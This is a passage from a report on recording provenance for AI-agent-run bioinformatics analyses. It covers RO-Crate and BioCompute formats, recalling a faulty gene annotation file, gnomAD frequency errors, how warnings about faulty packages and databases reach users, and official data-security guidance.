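The package list has to come from the installed software rather than the agent's account, because AI-written projects often leave most of the packages they need undeclared. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports that projects declaring three packages needed 37 on average.

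The log should also show why the agent made each choice. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model version, its exact input and the decision rule whenever a model's output determines what a workflow does next. If an agent chose an annotation file because an outdated help page recommended it, the laboratory could use this record to find the other runs that relied on the same page.

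Many agent frameworks save requests and replies separately from the scientific data, which makes it hard to trace a bad decision to the results it affected. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) present a system that stores both in one connected record. They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses the settings for each layer partly from its earlier choices. One bad choice can therefore affect every later layer, and a researcher can search the record to find where an error started and what it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the work shows that such searches are possible but not how well they work in practice.

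The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps one of the more complete records. It saves the request and reply for every call to an outside service, a description of the software environment, and a list of SHA-256 checksums. The agent can add to these records but is not supposed to change them. A single program regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without using an AI model.

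That program is valuable in a recall because an agent given the same request again may produce a different analysis. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that the same agent declared different packages when given the same programming task twice.

### Workflow Run RO-Crate and BioCompute Objects

An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with one file that describes the others in a form people and programs can read. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2024) extended the format to describe what happened when a pipeline ran. The extended version, Workflow Run RO-Crate, has three levels of detail.

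| Level | What it stores | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Each program that somebody ran, with its inputs and outputs, and optionally the times and the person responsible | Suits an agent that runs commands one at a time |
| Workflow Run Crate | A predefined pipeline, and the inputs, settings and outputs of one run | Shows whether a run used the faulty file |
| Provenance Run Crate | All of this, plus every step and the files passed between steps | Shows which steps to repeat |

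Leo and colleagues kept the number of required items small so that more systems would adopt the format. A valid record may therefore lack information needed for a recall.

A BioCompute Object describes an analysis in a standard format, which the engineering association IEEE adopted as standard 2791-2020. It combines a plain-text overview with details such as software versions and settings, according to *Recent Advances in Systems and Network Medicine*. Researchers can submit them to the US Food and Drug Administration for review through its precisionFDA platform. The format mainly helps a reviewer understand an analysis, while an RO-Crate can also hold the data and code.

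Galaxy, a website where biologists build and run pipelines without programming, has been able to export Workflow Run Crates since version 23. The user has to request the export after a successful run, which is easy to forget. Nextflow, a system for running pipelines from the command line, has a plugin that writes both formats at the end of each run. According to Nextflow's *nf-prov*, users have to switch the plugin on but don't need to change their pipelines.

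A folder of separate records is awkward to search when a laboratory has hundreds of runs. Nextflow's newer lineage feature keeps the records in one searchable store. In Seqera's *Getting started with data lineage*, a single command finds every agent run that used a particular model. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it does not record failed steps. If an agent tried one annotation file, got an error and switched to another, only the agent's log would show the first attempt.

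In Seqera's example, a report and its published copy have the same size but different checksums, presumably because Nextflow's standard method calculates them from a file's location and modification time instead of its contents. A laboratory could not match such a checksum with the one from a reference file's publisher, so it should also record a SHA-256 checksum for each reference file.

### Recalling a gene annotation file

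In the running example, suppose the laboratory learns that one release of its gene annotation file gave 40 of 20,000 genes the wrong names. It could proceed as follows:

1. Find the faulty file's checksum and search the records of all runs for it.
2. List everything that came from those runs, including later analyses that started from a finished table of counts.
3. Repeat an affected analysis with the faulty file. If the numbers differ from the published ones, something else has changed, and the laboratory has to find out what.
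4. Replace the annotation file, keep everything else the same, and run the analysis again.
5. Compare the significant genes, the biological themes and the conclusions that depend on them.
6. Tell the co-authors, the journal and anyone who received the data.

The laboratory may not have to start again from the sequencing files. If only the gene names were wrong, it can correct them in the count table and repeat the gene-set step. If the gene positions were wrong, it has to count the fragments again and may also have to repeat the alignment, because STAR can build those positions into its index.

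Many affected papers will probably need a corrected table but not a new conclusion. If the 40 genes are a random selection, each gene has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. For a paper that lists 400 genes, the chance that at least one has the wrong name is:

1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

For a paper whose conclusion depends on ten genes, the chance is only about 2%. The laboratory should check those papers first anyway, because an error in one of them would do more damage.

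A user of gnomAD, a database of how common genetic variants are, carried out a small recall of this kind. Version 4.0 had calculated some frequencies without counting everyone in the database, which made certain very rare variants look too common. Researchers looking for the cause of a rare disease usually discard common variants, so this error could have led them to discard the variant responsible.

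A user filtered the variants of 100 cases with gnomAD version 4.0 and again with the corrected version 4.1, and got the same counts. Worried by this, the user asked in the forum thread *The list of variants with incorrect allele frequencies in gnomAD-v4* which variants had been wrong. An unchanged result can mean that the fault did not affect those counts, or that the second run loaded the old file by mistake.

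The user then filtered the two database files directly, which left 182,467,865 variants in one and 181,594,644 in the other. The files therefore differed, but the fault had not affected the 100 cases. The user wrote in the same thread that this was because the filter relied on frequencies calculated without participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

### If the agent fetched "the latest" file

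The search in the first step fails if the agent recorded only that it downloaded "the latest" annotation file. *New GENCODE "knownGene" V49 for human (hg38/hg19) and VM38 for mouse (mm39)* (Perez, 2025) announced release 49 on 31 October 2025. GENCODE published release 50 in June 2026, so the same instruction could have produced two different files within eight months.

To find the affected results, the laboratory needs to know both when the agent downloaded the data and which website it used. gnomAD corrected its frequencies in April 2024, but the genome browser at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which many biologists use instead of the original databases, did not announce the corrected version until 30 September (Perez, 2024, *New gnomAD v4.1 tracks for hg38*). An agent that downloaded the newest version from that site in the summer would have received the faulty one.

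Sometimes the results contain a clue to which version of a component produced them. For example, the number of rows in the dexamethasone table was enough to suggest which Ensembl release was used. Without such a clue, the laboratory has to treat every run from the period as possibly affected.

Bioinfoysis, an agent for biological data analysis, confirms that the files it reports exist and stores a checksum for each published output, according to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). But finding and correcting the affected results starts from the faulty input, which these checksums do not identify.

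The old file may also be hard to recover. The Genomic Data Commons (GDC), a US archive of cancer data, switched its gene annotation from GENCODE release 22 to release 36. GDC's *New Release of Beat AML Mutations, CPTAC Cases, and Fusion Data* explains that researchers can no longer browse the files made with release 22 and can download them only with the files' identifiers or a saved list from an earlier download. A laboratory that kept neither would struggle to repeat its original analysis.

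### How users learn about a fault

Warnings about malicious packages spread fastest. After PyPI quickly quarantined embiggen, a public database of malicious packages added the malicious version at 11:41 UTC on 8 June 2026 (OSV's *MAL-2026-5314*, 2026), about eight and a half hours after its release. Python's own advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-231* (2026), followed on 25 June.

Both entries give the exact version in a form that a program can compare with a lock file, so a laboratory could check all its old environments automatically. A laboratory that relied only on Python's advisories would have waited 17 days. These systems do not normally list ordinary calculation errors.

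Database operators mostly announce faults on their own websites. The *Data Release Notes* for GDC's Data Release 44 report that GDC had replaced most of a set of raw mutation files because the earlier versions lacked variants from chromosomes 10 and 20. GDC also published a list of the files that still awaited replacement. The list is more useful than a general warning because a laboratory can compare it with its own records.

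Users often find the faults. In March 2026, gnomAD (2026) corrected a setting after users reported that it had wrongly flagged some variants as low confidence. In the forum thread *Missing genes in TOPMed gencode30 gtf file*, a researcher reported that an annotation file lacked 235 genes present in the matching expression data. The person who replied said that some of the project's annotations might be out of date and recommended an older GENCODE release. Someone who had downloaded the same file but did not follow the forum could easily have missed this advice.

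Corrections to papers are slower still. The retraction of the cancer microbiome paper, for example, took more than four years.

| Component | Usual warning | Time taken in these cases | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Quarantine, then a security advisory | 9 minutes to quarantine, 17 days to Python's advisory | People installing it, or scanning old environments |
| Database | Release notes, forum posts and mailing lists | About five months for gnomAD's correction to reach Santa Cruz | People who read the notes or joined the list |
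| Paper | Correction or retraction | More than four years for the cancer microbiome | People who return to the journal's page |

None of these systems notifies everyone who downloaded a faulty database release. Many public databases let people download files without registering, so the curators don't know whom to contact. Mailing lists reach only subscribers, and a researcher whose AI agent chose the database may not know one exists.

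A partial solution would be to publish the checksums of faulty releases in one place, much as security databases already list vulnerable package versions. A laboratory's computer could then check its run records against the list every night. Curators would not need to know who their users are, but the list would help only laboratories that had recorded the checksums of the files they used.

### Who is responsible?

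Database curators can best say which entries were wrong and when. They also decide how much to finish before a release. The announcement *gnomAD v4.0 release* called that version a "minimum viable product", meaning that the team had postponed some features to give users the main data sooner. This is reasonable if users know about it, but an agent that looks only for the highest version number will not find out that features were postponed.

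It seems fair to ask volunteer maintainers to state clearly in the release notes when a fix changes numerical results, though they cannot be expected to trace everyone who used their software. The note would take a few minutes to write and would save each laboratory from discovering the change separately.

The laboratory remains responsible for what it publishes, even if an agent chose the faulty file. It also has to judge whether a corrected result still supports the conclusion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* points out that a record can show how a table of microbes was produced without showing why one of them was considered important.

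AI developers decide what an agent records by default. If the agent discards its downloads and saves only a summary, the user cannot reconstruct the missing details. Developers could make agents record the actual release number instead of "latest" and save a checksum before using any reference file.

Journals could ask for the run record along with the paper. *Bioinformatics tools developed to support BioCompute Objects* notes that descriptions of bioinformatics pipelines frequently omit important information, so a methods section is a poor substitute. If these records were searchable, journals could also find other papers that used a faulty release instead of waiting for their authors to come forward.

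### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published recommendations for protecting the data that AI systems use. The recommendations are mainly for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025), but much of the advice also suits research laboratories.

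NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that curators attach a checksum to all raw data, recheck the data periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. It advises users to compare checksums when they download data and to discard files that do not match. It also advises users to keep a signed, tamper-evident record of where data came from and what happened to it. A laboratory that did this would have much of what it needs to find affected analyses.

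The agencies also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. This may be realistic for a small, carefully checked collection. But the curators of an archive such as GenBank could not honestly sign such a broad statement, because they know that some of its entries are wrong.

Many of the examples concern huge collections of web pages and images for training AI models. Some of these collections contain only links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address and replace the material there. The agencies estimate that an effective attack can cost as little as $60. Most reference databases store their own data, so this attack is less relevant to them. But it could work against a Bioconda package that downloads files from another website after installation, if that website's address expired and the package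 did not verify a checksum.

The guidance does not ask curators to notify people who have downloaded faulty data. A laboratory could follow all the advice for users and still not learn that a release it used last year was wrong.
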